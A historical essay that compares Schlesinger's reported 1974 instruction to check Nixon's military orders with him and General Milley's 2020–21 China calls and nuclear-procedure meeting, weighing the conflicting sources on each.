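Four years earlier Nixon had ordered a nuclear alert himself, and the result was not reassuring. US nuclear forces secretly went on alert for two weeks in October 1969, under the name of a readiness test. *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the White House kept the reason even from General Earle Wheeler, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Wheeler wrote to the defense secretary afterwards that it was difficult to measure the operation's success without knowing its objectives. He suggested that next time the two of them and the senior commanders should at least be told its purpose.

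State Department historians with full access to the classified record also could not determine why Nixon ordered the alert. He may have wanted Moscow to believe that he might use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, so that it would press the North Vietnamese to negotiate, or he may have wanted to deter a Soviet strike on China. The CIA found no sign of acute Soviet concern during the alert.

In 1969 the president made the decision, but the officers who carried it out could not advise on it because they did not know its purpose. In 1973 Defense Secretary Schlesinger and Joint Chiefs chairman Moorer knew what the alert was for and helped choose it, but the record does not show that the president consented. Schlesinger, who had directed Moorer to issue the 1973 order, reportedly told the military a year later not to act on Nixon's nuclear orders without checking first.

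## Rerouting the leader's orders: Schlesinger in 1974

In the last weeks of Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger probably told General George Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that White House orders to the military had to go to Schlesinger first, though most of the evidence for this comes from Schlesinger himself. The evidence is much weaker for the better-known story that he told commanders to check any nuclear launch order with him or Kissinger.

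### Why Schlesinger was worried

Nixon had alarmed Admiral Zumwalt, then head of the Navy, at a meeting with the Joint Chiefs on December 22, 1973. Zumwalt thought Nixon wanted to know whether they would support "fascist" courses of action. He asked General Creighton Abrams of the Army if he had the same impression, and Abrams said he didn't want to talk about it or to have heard it. But Admiral Moorer, then chairman, who was also at the meeting, noted four days later that he hadn't seen Nixon so relaxed in a long time. Poole gives both accounts. Blaine Taylor writes for Warfare History Network that Zumwalt's was the one Schlesinger remembered.

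Another warning concerned nuclear weapons. Senator Alan Cranston of California reportedly warned Schlesinger about the need to keep "a berserk President" from starting a nuclear war. Nixon reportedly told a group of congressmen that he could pick up the telephone in his office and "in 25 minutes 70 million people will be dead". The remark was a roughly accurate description of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, which is probably why it frightened people, but the evidence that he said it is hearsay. TIME's *An Anonymous Trump Official Claims Insiders Are ‘Thwarting’ Him* introduces it with "the story goes".

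In the spring of 1974 Joseph Laitin, a spokesman at the Office of Management and Budget, asked Schlesinger whether the president could order a nuclear strike without the defense secretary knowing, and what would happen if Nixon refused to leave office and called in troops. Seymour Hersh reported the conversation in *The Atlantic* in 1983 and quoted Schlesinger as saying that he had seen enough not to "run risks with the future of the United States". Taylor gives a more dramatic version, taken from Anthony Summers's biography of Nixon, in which a wild-eyed president knocks Laitin over at the foot of a White House staircase. Laitin then phones Schlesinger, who hangs up without answering.

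When Schlesinger explained his fears in detail, he talked about troops in Washington. General Robert Cushman, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had been Nixon's national security aide in the 1950s, and Schlesinger thought he might go along with a request from the White House. The nearest available troops were Marines at a barracks in the capital and at Quantico, Virginia. Schlesinger dreaded having to send the Army to confront them, which he said would have been "a bloody mess".

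Schlesinger's fears may have had some basis. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that on August 2, 1974, Haig raised the possibility of ringing the White House with the 82nd Airborne Division to protect Nixon. Kissinger called the idea nonsense, and Haig agreed, saying he only wanted Kissinger to know what ideas were going around.

### The newspaper reports and Ford's anger

Nixon resigned on August 9. On August 25 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had kept a "tight rein" during his last days in office. According to an unnamed senior Pentagon official, Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly and order them to block the "constitutional process". The official called the danger hypothetical. A news digest, *Saturday August 24, 1974* (1974), summarizes the report and adds that Schlesinger and Brown had decided together to monitor orders from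 any source. It dates Schlesinger's worry to late July or early August, when Nixon's impeachment or resignation seemed "inevitable". Neither the digest nor TIME's quotations from the report mention nuclear weapons.

President Ford was stunned to learn that Schlesinger himself had given reporters the story at a press luncheon. The OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense* quotes Ford's memoirs, where he wrote that suggesting commanders might become involved in "illegal action" at such a moment was "to stab our armed forces in the back". He called it "inexcusable" in a defense secretary. Ford had also been assured that nobody had taken any such measures, which is hard to reconcile with Schlesinger's account.

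In his memoirs, Ford objects mostly to the insult to the armed forces. The OSD Historical Office's *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, the closing chapter of the same official history, attributes his anger instead to his view that Schlesinger was undermining presidential authority. Ford thought about dismissing him at once but wanted to show continuity after the first presidential resignation. He fired Schlesinger in November 1975, after quarrels over military operations in Southeast Asia and the defense budget.

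### Several versions of one instruction

Schlesinger never withdrew the story. In a 1991 interview with Pentagon historians, he said he had given instructions that commanders should send "any order from the White House that came in other than through me" directly to him and not act on it. He said he had wanted to protect the integrity of the chain of command and had never discussed the matter with Ford.

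The words "other than through me" were obviously aimed at Nixon and Kissinger's practice of bypassing the defense secretary and dealing directly with Moorer, which they had done for years. Moorer retired at the start of July 1974, and Brown mostly avoided working that way. By law, military orders went from the president through the defense secretary, so an instruction to stop orders that skipped the secretary could count as a reminder of that rule. Requiring his approval for every presidential order would have given him a veto he did not have.

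The accounts differ on exactly this point:

| Source of the account | Orders covered | What commanders were to do |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports, August 1974 | Any order from the White House | Tell Schlesinger at once and not act without his say |
| Schlesinger, 1991 interview | White House orders that did not come through him | Send them to him and not act on them |
| Admiral James Holloway, quoted by Taylor | Any order | Act only if all the Joint Chiefs agreed |
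| Garrett Graff, 2022 | Any nuclear launch order | Check with Schlesinger or Kissinger first |
| Anonymous officer, quoted by Graff, 2022 | Deployments of troops | Wait for Kissinger's co-signature |

The official history is inconsistent. One chapter quotes Schlesinger's limited wording, while the closing chapter describes a scheme to have any order from Nixon "vetted and potentially canceled by him".

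Holloway, who had just succeeded Zumwalt as head of the Navy, gave the most vivid account. He remembered Brown coming straight from Schlesinger's office, his hands shaking as he read from notes. Brown said that Schlesinger wanted the chiefs to agree that nobody would carry out an order unless all of them consented, because of fears of a coup involving the military. "We almost fell off our chairs," Holloway said. The chiefs didn't want to speculate about a "screwy order" from the president, and trusted that five men with an average of 40 years' experience would find a way to do the right thing. Holloway does not say that they gave Schlesinger the agreement he wanted, so the instruction may not have gone beyond the chiefs.

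Brown sounded calmer. He said Schlesinger "had a responsibility to raise these sort of matters", and that normal procedure already prevented a president from getting an order to the troops without the Pentagon's knowledge. Such orders had to go to a high-level command center. Brown said he would have the order in two minutes and be in the secretary's office 30 seconds later.

### When the story became nuclear

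Hersh's 1983 article mentions nuclear weapons as background because Laitin had asked about them in the spring of 1974, in the same conversation as troops. His question does not show that Schlesinger gave an order about nuclear weapons that summer. But by the time Schlesinger died in 2014, the claim that he had was common enough for obituaries to credit him with thwarting possible orders to use either troops or nuclear weapons.

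Garrett Graff, a journalist and historian, described the instruction as explicitly nuclear in a 2017 *Politico* article and again in *Watergate: A New History* (2022). He wrote that Schlesinger sent word to military leaders to check with him or Kissinger before executing any nuclear launch order from Nixon. In Axios' *First look*, published when the book came out, Graff said that nobody had found proof until he located a soldier who had served in a nuclear-armed unit in August 1974 and remembered the order.

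The soldier's recollection doesn't match the order Graff describes. The soldier, an officer who asked for anonymity, paraphrased a message he saw one night in Bavaria as "No troops shall be deployed unless co-signed by Dr. Henry Kissinger". The message ended with Schlesinger's name. It concerned troops, and its connection to nuclear weapons seems to come from the kind of unit that received it. He was recalling the wording almost 50 years later.

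Kissinger's role is also odd, because he and Schlesinger were on terrible terms. In early June 1974, Schlesinger told his staff to "accept no guidance 'under the sun'" from the State Department and to report any that arrived to him. Yet two months later, on the officer's account, he made troop movements depend on Kissinger's signature as secretary of state. This is possible, since Kissinger was also national security adviser and a second person to approve orders would help if Schlesinger could not be found, but it makes the officer's memory less convincing. The June instruction makes the basic story more believable, however, since it shows that Schlesinger was already telling subordinates to report other people's directions to him and wait for his own.

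An instruction about "any order from the White House" literally covers a launch order, so the nuclear version of the story has some basis. But the fears that Schlesinger described in detail were about troops, and the accounts of his talk with Brown are about a coup. Most likely, he gave a general instruction and later writers, thinking of Nixon's remark about 70 million dead, applied it to launch orders.

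### Kutler's case against the story

Stanley Kutler, a leading historian of Watergate, thought none of it had happened. In *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, published by History News Network, he argued that the story came from Schlesinger alone and that no document or other official corroborated it.

Kutler examined the messages the Pentagon did send. On August 8, Brown advised commanders at home and abroad to be more vigilant. On August 9, two messages went out over Schlesinger's name, one passing on Ford's confidence in the armed forces and the other promising Ford their full support. Kutler called these two boilerplate. More than a decade later, he interviewed officers about them. Moorer thought Schlesinger's message "ridiculous" because no officer could act outside the chain of command. General Bruce Palmer, who had headed the Readiness Command in Florida, found it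 insulting to people in uniform.

Kutler was mostly right about the source. The unnamed official of August 1974 turned out to be Schlesinger or someone repeating him. The Pentagon's historians evidently believed Schlesinger, but their official history adds no independent witness. For the instruction itself, it cites his 1991 interview and Ford's memoirs, which describe press reports that originated with Schlesinger.

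His claim that no other official supported Schlesinger is too strong. If Taylor quotes them correctly, Brown and Holloway both did, and Holloway heard Brown repeat the instruction from notes. Taylor's article has no footnotes, so these quotations are hard to trace. But they describe a spoken instruction, and it would not be surprising if nobody kept the notes.

The officers Kutler interviewed could not settle the matter. Moorer had retired on July 1, so he was not in a position to know what Schlesinger told Brown later that month. Palmer was reacting to the messages of August 9, not to a private instruction to the chairman. Brown's message of August 8 is the only wartime-style signal in Kutler's essay that might relate to the instruction, though it might equally have concerned the alertness of the forces during the handover. According to Kutler, it urged commanders not to be eager to implement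 "the order", and he added "whatever that meant" without exploring it further.

Troy (2017), in *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?*, gives the usual reply that nobody would have written such orders down. He also finds it easier to believe that Schlesinger risked his career than that he risked his reputation by making up such a story. That is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with Graff's evidence. There would be few documents to find if the instruction stayed between Schlesinger, Brown and the chiefs. But if it reached a unit in Bavaria as a signed message, many people must have sent, relayed and filed it, so the lack of any copy counts against that version, though one could still be classified.

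Kutler also wrote that, apart from Schlesinger's remarks, there was no evidence that Nixon or his staff considered military resistance. Haig's comment about the 82nd Airborne is a small exception. But Kutler may well be right that Nixon was beaten by the first week of August, and Schlesinger could still have taken precautions even if the danger wasn't real.

### What it could have done to a launch order

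Nixon's order to launch nuclear weapons would have gone to the Pentagon command center, where officers would have authenticated it and sent the launch message to the forces. If Schlesinger's instruction did cover nuclear weapons, it could have stopped the order only in the short interval between authentication and the sending of the message.

The officers on duty in the command center, and perhaps their counterparts at the Strategic Air Command in Omaha, therefore needed to obey the instruction, because they would send the message, not Brown or the chiefs. Apart from Graff's version, the accounts describe Schlesinger talking to Brown and Brown talking to the chiefs. Unless somebody also told the duty officers, they would have followed their normal procedure. If somebody had told them, an officer with an authenticated order from the president would have had to hold it back on the defense secretary's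 instruction.

An officer who waited for Schlesinger before carrying out a troop order would have had a decent justification, because the law put the defense secretary between the president and the commanders. The justification is weaker for a nuclear order. As Blair noted, the defense secretary has no part in confirming one, so waiting for Schlesinger would have added a step to the launch procedure.

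Time was the other obstacle. Brown's two and a half minutes were fast enough to catch a troop movement, which takes hours. A launch message could have gone through in less time if the system of 1974 was anywhere near as fast as the one Blair described. Brown's estimate also assumed that he and Schlesinger were both at their desks. In the middle of the night, launch crews would probably have received their orders before Schlesinger heard of them.

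Nixon also had ways around Schlesinger. If he had given the order to Schlesinger directly, it would have come "through" him, and the instruction, in its 1991 wording, would not have applied. Schlesinger would have had to refuse the order himself. Nixon could then have dismissed him and turned to his deputy, William Clements, who got on far better with Nixon than with Schlesinger. Nixon had already forced out an attorney general and his deputy to get rid of Cox. Taylor believes that Nixon could have got troops to Washington by firing Schlesinger, and that the Joint Chiefs would have acquiesced. But a dismissal would have taken time and involved more people, and the delay might have mattered a great deal if Nixon had given the military a sudden order on a quiet night.

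In a real attack, the same delay would have been dangerous. Schlesinger feared that a hostile power might take advantage of the crisis in Washington, yet none of the versions makes an exception for incoming missiles. A president with under ten minutes to decide would have lost some of that time to a phone call. Schlesinger's own wording of the instruction named nobody else who could release the order if he was out of reach. The check could therefore have stopped a lawful and justified order. Officers would probably have ignored the instruction once they saw missiles on their screens, but then the check would have worked only when they agreed that it should.

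Graff's version also names Kissinger, which covers the case where Schlesinger was absent but gives a decision on nuclear launch to a secretary of state, who was outside the chain of command.

A president could lawfully extend nuclear authority to others by signing instructions. On the day he took office, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Ford received a briefing on the nuclear war plan. He also sent Schlesinger a memorandum that put into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency, which dated back to Eisenhower. No president had authorized Schlesinger's own instruction, and it is unclear whether he ever cancelled it or it lapsed when Nixon left. Because the instruction was only spoken, a commander who had heard of it could not look up whether it still applied. Decades later, Bob Woodward and Robert Costa referred to the episode with the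 phrase "pulling a Schlesinger" in their book *Peril*.

### Stories of delayed orders in 1969

Two stories from Nixon's first year describe advisors holding up an order after he had given it.

On April 15, 1969, North Korea shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 men on board. Summers's biography, *The Arrogance of Power* (2000), cites George Carver, a CIA specialist on Vietnam, as saying that a drunken Nixon ordered a nuclear strike in response. Kissinger then supposedly telephoned the Joint Chiefs, and they agreed to do nothing until Nixon sobered up in the morning.

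Carver's account is weak evidence because he was not a party to the call he described, and the story appeared in print more than 30 years later. Bruce Charles, an Air Force pilot based in South Korea at the time, told NPR in 2010 that he spent hours on alert after the shootdown, ready to fly a nuclear strike against a North Korean airfield, before standing down. His account is evidence that someone was preparing a nuclear option, but not that Nixon ordered a strike, since commanders can ready aircraft without a decision to use them. Declassified records show that Nixon's advisers debated conventional retaliation and that the Pentagon drafted nuclear contingency plans for Korea in the following months. No presidential order to use nuclear weapons has turned up.

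The other story has better evidence, though it did not involve nuclear weapons. In August 1969 hijackers took an American airliner to Damascus, and Nixon, relaxing with friends, told Kissinger to bomb the airport there. Kissinger and Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, moved aircraft carriers into position and otherwise did nothing. The next day Nixon dropped the matter. The account comes from Kissinger, who took part, but he told it decades later and it flatters him.

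If both stories are true, the advisors succeeded because they received the orders themselves and could delay them, so nobody had to tell a duty officer to disobey the president. Bombing an airport takes hours of preparation, and Nixon's mood could change in that time. The nuclear strike in Carver's story would also have needed targets and aircraft, because Nixon hadn't picked a ready-made option from the war plan and sent it to missile crews. If he had, Kissinger's call to the Joint Chiefs would have had the same problem as Schlesinger's instruction five years later.

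## General Milley's calls and meeting, October 2020 to January 2021

General Milley's actions at the end of Trump's first term are better documented than the events of 1974, when hardly anyone wrote anything down. The sources include two memoranda to Congress, sworn testimony, a transcript of a phone call and a book based on more than 200 interviews, but people still disagree about his actions.

People debating Milley's actions tend to conflate four events. Milley held video calls with General Li Zuocheng, chief of the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department, on October 30, 2020, and January 8, 2021. Later that day, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned Milley to ask whether President Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Immediately afterward, Milley reviewed the launch procedures with his staff.

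Most of the public story comes from Woodward and Costa's *Peril* (2023), first published in September 2021. Milley responded that month in his memoranda and under oath. The records support his account of the calls to Li fairly well, but they are much less useful for the meeting, where the dispute is over a sentence or two that he spoke.

### What China was afraid of

Milley described the background to the calls in his memorandum *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*. In July 2020 the United States closed China's consulate in Houston, and China ordered the American consulate in Chengdu to close. In August Chinese scholars began to warn that the Trump administration might provoke a conflict to win the November election. Chinese officers raised the same fear in September, and state media speculated about an "October Surprise". By mid-October the Chinese military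 was accusing the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea. On October 21 foreign media claimed that all five of China's regional commands were on high alert.

Woodward and Costa add that secret intelligence showed the Chinese believed the United States was about to attack so that Trump could present himself as a savior before the vote. Milley thought the idea preposterous. He offered to discuss the intelligence with senators in a closed session, so the public has only descriptions of it. Some signs of the fear were public, though. A Chinese military spokesperson acknowledged the rumors on October 29. An anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that, after a call between the two countries' defense chiefs in August, Beijing had ordered its troops in the South China Sea not to fire the first shot. Chinese leaders seem to have been nervous but eager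 to avoid starting a conflict.

Milley worried that a country expecting an attack might strike first. Woodward and Costa compare the situation to 1983, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer fed Soviet fears of a surprise nuclear attack.

### The October call

On October 22 Defense Secretary Mark Esper held a video conference with Milley and Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific. Milley wrote that Esper directed him to contact his Chinese counterpart. Milley's staff requested the call through the American defense attaché's office in Beijing four days later, and the two generals spoke on October 30.

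Milley made the call over a secure video link that the Pentagon maintained for this purpose. Woodward and Costa describe it as a "back-channel line", which makes the call sound like something he kept from his superiors. Milley wrote that he had no other way to reach the Chinese military and that a call took days or weeks to arrange. He and Li had agreed in 2019 to talk every quarter. Eight people sat in on the October call, and Milley testified that he reported on it within 30 minutes. *Claims that top US general Mark Milley made ‘secret’ calls* (Seligman and Lippman, 2021) reports that two people familiar with the calls said Woodward and Costa's book greatly exaggerated them.

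The evidence that Esper ordered the call is mainly Milley's sworn testimony, with some support from the Chinese side. On October 29, the day before the call, the Chinese spokesperson acknowledged the rumors and claimed that Esper had assured China the United States had no plans to start a military crisis. If so, reassurance was already the defense secretary's policy, and Milley was repeating it to Li.

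### The January call

Trump fired Esper on November 9 and made Christopher Miller acting defense secretary. In *Peril*, Milley places an "urgent call" to Li at 7:03 a.m. on January 8, two days after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol. The reader naturally concludes that he called because of the attack.

According to Milley's memorandum, the two sides scheduled his January 8 call with the Chinese military before the attack on the Capitol. The Chinese military asked for the call on December 31 and offered January 8 or 15. On January 4 the two sides settled on January 8. On January 5 Milley's staff went over his talking points with the China office under the defense secretary, and on January 6 the official who ran that office held a preliminary call with a Chinese general.

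According to Woodward and Costa, Li asked Milley after the January 6 attack whether the United States was collapsing and whether its military was going to do something. Milley answered, "We are 100 percent steady", and said that democracy could be sloppy sometimes. The call lasted an hour and a half, half of which was interpretation, and eleven people attended on Milley's side. Milley thought afterward that Li was still rattled. Woodward and Costa write that Milley had misled Li, since he privately regarded January 6 as an attempted coup.

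Milley's next calls may have mattered more than the one to Li, because one of them changed what American forces did. He called Davidson about upcoming naval and bomber exercises near China and said, "I can't tell you what to do", but suggested that Davidson reconsider them. Davidson postponed them at once. He had the authority to do so, but he acted on the advice of a man outside the chain of command. Milley's two memoranda and his opening statement to the Senate do not mention the exercises. Milley also asked the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA to watch everything closely until Joe Biden's inauguration on January 20.

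According to reports on January 30, the Chinese military was lowering its readiness. Milley's reassurance, the postponed exercises, or the inauguration of a new president ten days earlier may have contributed.

### Did he promise Li a warning?

The most damaging claim is that Milley promised Li a warning if the United States was going to attack. OPB's *Milley defends calls to Chinese as effort to avoid conflict* (2021) reports it from excerpts of the book. The Washington Times (2021) described such a promise as highly unlikely, given the secrecy around military operations.

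Milley told the Senate that if an attack were coming "there would be plenty of communications before", according to Talking Points Memo's *The Biggest Takeaways From Milley's Fiery Senate Testimony*. The next day he told the House that he was "not going to tip off any enemy" about an actual plan, Task & Purpose reported.

Milley did not flatly deny in either answer that he said something of the kind. His Senate answer suggests he may have meant that great powers don't go to war without warning, and that he and Li would still be talking if things got that bad. That is a reasonable thing to tell a frightened general, though he put it carelessly. The remark was probably loose talk, since it is hard to believe that Milley meant to betray a war plan and announced it in front of eight or eleven American officials, who then circulated a summary.

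### Who approved the calls

Milley testified that he had coordinated with the staffs of Esper and Miller, and with other agencies, before and after both calls. Miller told Fox News that he "did not" authorize the China calls and that Milley should resign. The Fox News headline refers to "calls", although Miller was not yet in office for the October one.

Miller and Milley could both be telling the truth about the January call. According to Milley, Miller approved a general framework on December 14 for talks with China that gave priority to contacts by the chairman, and Miller's staff helped arrange the call. Milley briefed Miller in person afterwards, but he has not said that Miller personally approved the call in advance. If Miller approved only the framework, he could honestly say that he did not authorize the call, and Milley could still honestly say that he coordinated it if his talking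 points had gone through Miller's staff.

Trump said that Milley "never told me about calls being made to China" (Baldor and Burns, 2021, *Gen. Milley explains his calls with China over concerns about President Trump*). Milley did not claim to have told him, but testified that he informed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and White House chief of staff Mark Meadows shortly after the January call. If Trump heard nothing, his own appointees had not passed the information on. Milley could still have asked to speak to the president himself, since advising him was his job.

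### Pelosi's phone call

Pelosi announced on January 8 that she had spoken to Milley about keeping Trump from launching nuclear weapons. According to Woodward and Costa, she called Milley rather than Miller because the Senate had never confirmed Miller.

*Peril* prints a transcript of Milley's call with Pelosi, which conflicts with his own accounts in several places. Some differences are minor. In the book, he takes the call on his personal cell phone after an aide hands him a note giving the topic as succession and the Twenty-fifth Amendment. In his memorandum, he uses an unclassified government line, and the topic is undefined "urgent matters". A bigger difference concerns Trump's state of mind. Milley testified that he had told Pelosi he was "not qualified to determine the mental health of the President", but that statement appears in neither the printed transcript nor his memorandum.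 In the transcript, Pelosi calls Trump crazy and Milley soon replies, "I agree with you on everything."

Pelosi was angry, two days after a mob had broken into the Capitol, and Milley may have agreed with her just to end the call on good terms. But an officer who wants to stay out of politics shouldn't tell the leader of one party that he agrees with everything she has said about a president from the other.

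The accounts also differ on what Milley guaranteed. In his memorandum, he assured Pelosi that there was no chance of an "illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch", which is roughly what the procedures are meant to prevent. In the transcript, he also promises that the military will not do anything "crazy" or "immoral". Pelosi immediately asked, "Illegal by whose judgments of illegal?" Milley said that he was talking about the use of the military and gave her his word, though he had conceded earlier in the call that he had "no direct authority". The launch procedure has no test for whether an order is crazy or immoral, so the check he offered depended on him personally. Pelosi told him she wouldn't say that she was assured.

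### What he told the officers

After the call, Milley held a short meeting in his office. He wrote that it included the vice chairman, the watch officer from the National Military Command Center, and the Joint Staff's heads of intelligence and operations. The purpose was "to refresh on these procedures". Under oath, he denied trying to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command.

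*Peril* describes a tenser scene, in which Milley looks each officer in the eye and asks, "Got it?", and each one says, "Yes, sir." Balloon Juice, a political blog, reprinted the scene from CNN's report. The fullest quotation of his instructions is in the Arms Control Association's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control*, which takes it from the *New York Times*. It includes the line "You've got to make sure that the right people are on the net."

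Two Republicans, Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jim Banks (now also a senator), asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate in August 2022. Senator Grassley's office (2025) later published their letter again. A Washington Post summary of the book appears in Greenberg and Jacobson (2021), in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*, a PolitiFact article. The wording of the instruction gets stronger as it passes from one account to another:

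| Account | What Milley told the officers |
|---|---|
| Milley's memorandum and testimony | A refresher on the existing procedures |
| Milley's words as *Peril* quotes them | Follow the procedure whoever calls, "And I'm part of that procedure" |
| Washington Post summary, in Greenberg and Jacobson | Only the president can give the order, but Milley also has to be involved |
| CNN summary, in Balloon Juice | Take no orders from anyone unless Milley is involved |
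| Grassley and Banks, in the letter from Senator Grassley's office | Take an oath not to act on the president's orders without checking with Milley first |

The "oath" was exaggerated in the same way. The book says "Milley considered it an oath", which describes Milley's own view. According to the letter, he made each officer take an oath.

The quoted words are a reminder, and a mostly accurate one, since the chairman does take part in the decision conference. Milley also had a better claim to instruct these officers than the critics allow. He wrote that the chairman operates the National Military Command System, which carries nuclear orders, and publishes its emergency procedures. He was talking to the staff of his own command center about his own manual, whereas Schlesinger had no written procedure to support him in 1974.

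However, "I'm part of that procedure" is only true until the president directs otherwise. Lindsay Cohn, a professor at the Naval War College, told Greenberg and Jacobson that nothing stops the president or the defense secretary from giving the order directly to the head of Strategic Command. If Trump had called the command center and said to leave Milley out, an officer who took Milley's words as a reminder of the procedure would have been puzzled, asked questions and perhaps gone ahead, while one who took them to mean "not without me" would have refused to act until Milley came on the line. Milley's quoted words don't make clear which the officer should do, and anyone giving instructions about nuclear launch two days after a riot at the Capitol should have covered that case.

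General John Hyten, the vice chairman, would be the best witness because he had run Strategic Command and knew the procedures as well as anyone. He spoke at the Atlantic Council on September 17, 2021, three days after the first reports about the book. In *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discusses the future of deterrence*, Mezey (2021) reports Hyten's remark that as a member of the Joint Chiefs he was no longer in the chain of command, which was equally true of Milley. Mezey records nothing from him about the January meeting.

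It is also unclear how much Miller knew. Milley testified that he told Miller at once about Pelosi's call, but he did not say in that statement that he told Miller what he had said to the officers.

### Reassuring an adversary and restraining a president

In his calls to Li, Milley described the president's intentions so that Li would not act on a mistaken belief about them. The calls took no power away from Trump. If he had ordered an attack on China the next morning, they would not have affected whether anyone carried it out. An advisor can give this kind of reassurance while remaining completely loyal to the president, and it works best when the advisor really knows what the president wants.

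The meeting makes sense only if the president's intentions might have been the problem. Even by the mildest account, Milley was preparing officers for a call that might not come through the usual channels.

Grassley and Banks found a contradiction in Milley's statements. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021), Milley testified under oath that he was "certain" Trump did not intend to attack China. Grassley and Banks asked why he had then told the book's authors that he had to take every precaution against an attack.

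Milley's assurances about China and his worries about Trump seem mostly consistent. He could be sure that there was no plan to attack China and unsure what an angry president might order somewhere else. In *Peril* he believes that Trump doesn't want a war but is willing to order strikes, and the country he named to Pelosi was Iran. "You never know what a president's trigger point is," he told his staff. But he couldn't reasonably be certain about the next twelve days. If he thought that Trump was in serious mental decline, as Woodward and Costa report, he knew at most what Trump intended at the time, and he told Li and the Senate something firmer than that.

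A serious promise to warn Li of an attack would have been presented as reassurance, but it would also have restrained the president by taking away surprise. Milley would have made that promise to the other side's top general. That is why the remark matters so much, even though it was probably careless.

### The case that he overstepped

The critics' strongest argument concerns what Milley did on January 8 rather than his calls to Li. That morning the country's highest-ranking officer believed that the president was mentally unwell. He told the Speaker of the House by phone that he agreed with her on everything, and he gave her his personal guarantee about the use of force, domestic as well as foreign. Then he called in the officers who would transmit a launch order, told them that he was part of the procedure, and made each of them confirm it to him in person. The acting defense secretary,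 the civilian whom the law placed above those officers, learned about the call with the Speaker but not, as far as Milley's statements show, about the instruction to the officers.

Each step has an innocent explanation, but together they look as if Milley decided the president needed supervision and took it upon himself to provide it. Grassley and Banks argue that this is worse than what Schlesinger did, because Schlesinger was a civilian in the chain of command and Milley was a military officer outside it. They also ask whether the instruction is still in force and, if not, who withdrew it.

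When Grassley and Banks asked Milley whether the books portrayed him accurately, he replied that he had never read them. They say that nearly all the interviews for *Peril* were taped, so he could have checked what he said without reading the book.

### The case that he did his job

The defense of Milley's calls starts with his duties as chairman. Pentagon guidance for 2020 told the department to make contact with the Chinese military routine, to keep incidents from growing into crises, and named the chairman as one of the people to do it. When China showed signs of expecting an attack, Milley's civilian superior told him to call, and he did so with a room full of witnesses. In January, the Chinese asked for the conversation. Refusing to talk to them two days after the Capitol attack would have meant taking a risk with a nuclear power for the sake of appearances.

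The historian Richard Kohn told Greenberg and Jacobson that such calls fall within established practice. James Joyner of the Marine Corps University thought that a simple reassurance on the record was "not only acceptable but sound", but that a promise to disobey Trump would have been "highly inappropriate".

Just before the meeting, House Speaker Pelosi had asked Milley whether the nuclear launch system was safe, so it would have been odd for him not to check with the people who ran it. Cohn said that no rule limits what a chairman may discuss with commanders, and that what matters is what Milley said. Peter Feaver told Greenberg and Jacobson that an order following normal protocols would come through Milley, and that one that didn't "should raise red flags". On that view, Milley was telling the officers to notice something any competent officer ought to notice. He did not ask them to refuse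 an order, and he told Pelosi that only the president could give one.

On the public evidence, I agree more with Milley's defenders. The calls to Li were part of his job, except possibly for one sentence. The meeting was probably a lawful reminder that Milley hoped would have a further effect. Whether it amounted to rerouting depends on what the officers thought they had agreed to, which none of them has said publicly.

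### What happened to Milley

Senator Marco Rubio called for Milley's dismissal as soon as the story broke, and Trump called him treasonous and "a complete nutjob". President Biden said he had great confidence in him. Milley served out his term and retired in September 2023. That month, after Trump made a remark about execution, Milley said he would make sure his family was safe.

The first official inquiry ended in Milley's favor without explanation. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) told Grassley and Banks on May 3 that further investigation was "not warranted". The inspector general, Robert Storch, said he had personally reviewed hundreds of pages, some of them classified, and had asked Milley for more documents. His letter contains no findings on the four questions they had raised: the chain of command, civilian control, disrespect towards the president and the accuracy of Milley's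 testimony. Grassley and Banks (2023) replied that he had not offered "one shred of evidence", and they had a point. A reasoned finding on the January meeting would have protected Milley or clarified for the next chairman what the role allows.

Milley had become one of Trump's harshest critics, calling him "fascist to the core" (Fortune, 2025). On January 20, 2025, hours before Trump returned to office, Biden gave Milley a "full and unconditional" pardon and also pardoned other officials he thought Trump might pursue (Parloff, 2025, *Biden Grants Preemptive Pardons to Milley, Fauci, and Others*).

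Milley's pardon covered crimes but did not protect his security clearance, security detail or rank, and the new administration went after all three. Eight days after the pardon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took away Milley's security detail and ordered the acting inspector general to investigate his conduct, including whether he had undermined the chain of command. Trump had fired the inspector general, Storch, only days before. Shane (2025), in *Hegseth strips Milley of security detail, orders investigation*, reported that criminal charges or a retroactive demotion could follow. Hegseth also revoked Milley's clearance, according to the Washington Times (2025). The Pentagon described the inquiry more narrowly in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s acting inspector general reviewing order of Mark Milley investigation*, saying it would help Hegseth decide whether to reopen the decision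 on Milley's retirement rank.

In May 2025 Grassley and Banks asked the new acting inspector general to answer their earlier questions after he finished answering Hegseth's. The inquiry had produced no result by that December, according to an opinion piece in the Armed Forces Press (2025), which said that investigations of other public figures had moved much faster. The DoD Office of Inspector General does not seem to have published any findings from the inquiry since, although it published a report on another retired general, Antonio Aguto, in March 2026.

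Trump declared Biden's pardons void because Biden's staff had used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, though he accepted that the courts should decide. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls Biden Pardons ‘Void’ Because of Autopen Usage* lists Milley among the recipients who would be exposed if the argument succeeded. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi was reviewing the pardons, according to Axios' *AG Pam Bondi reviewing Biden pardons signed by autopen* (2025). Trump's argument looks weak because a 2005 Justice Department opinion found that a president need not be present when someone affixes his signature, and Biden says he made every clemency decision himself.

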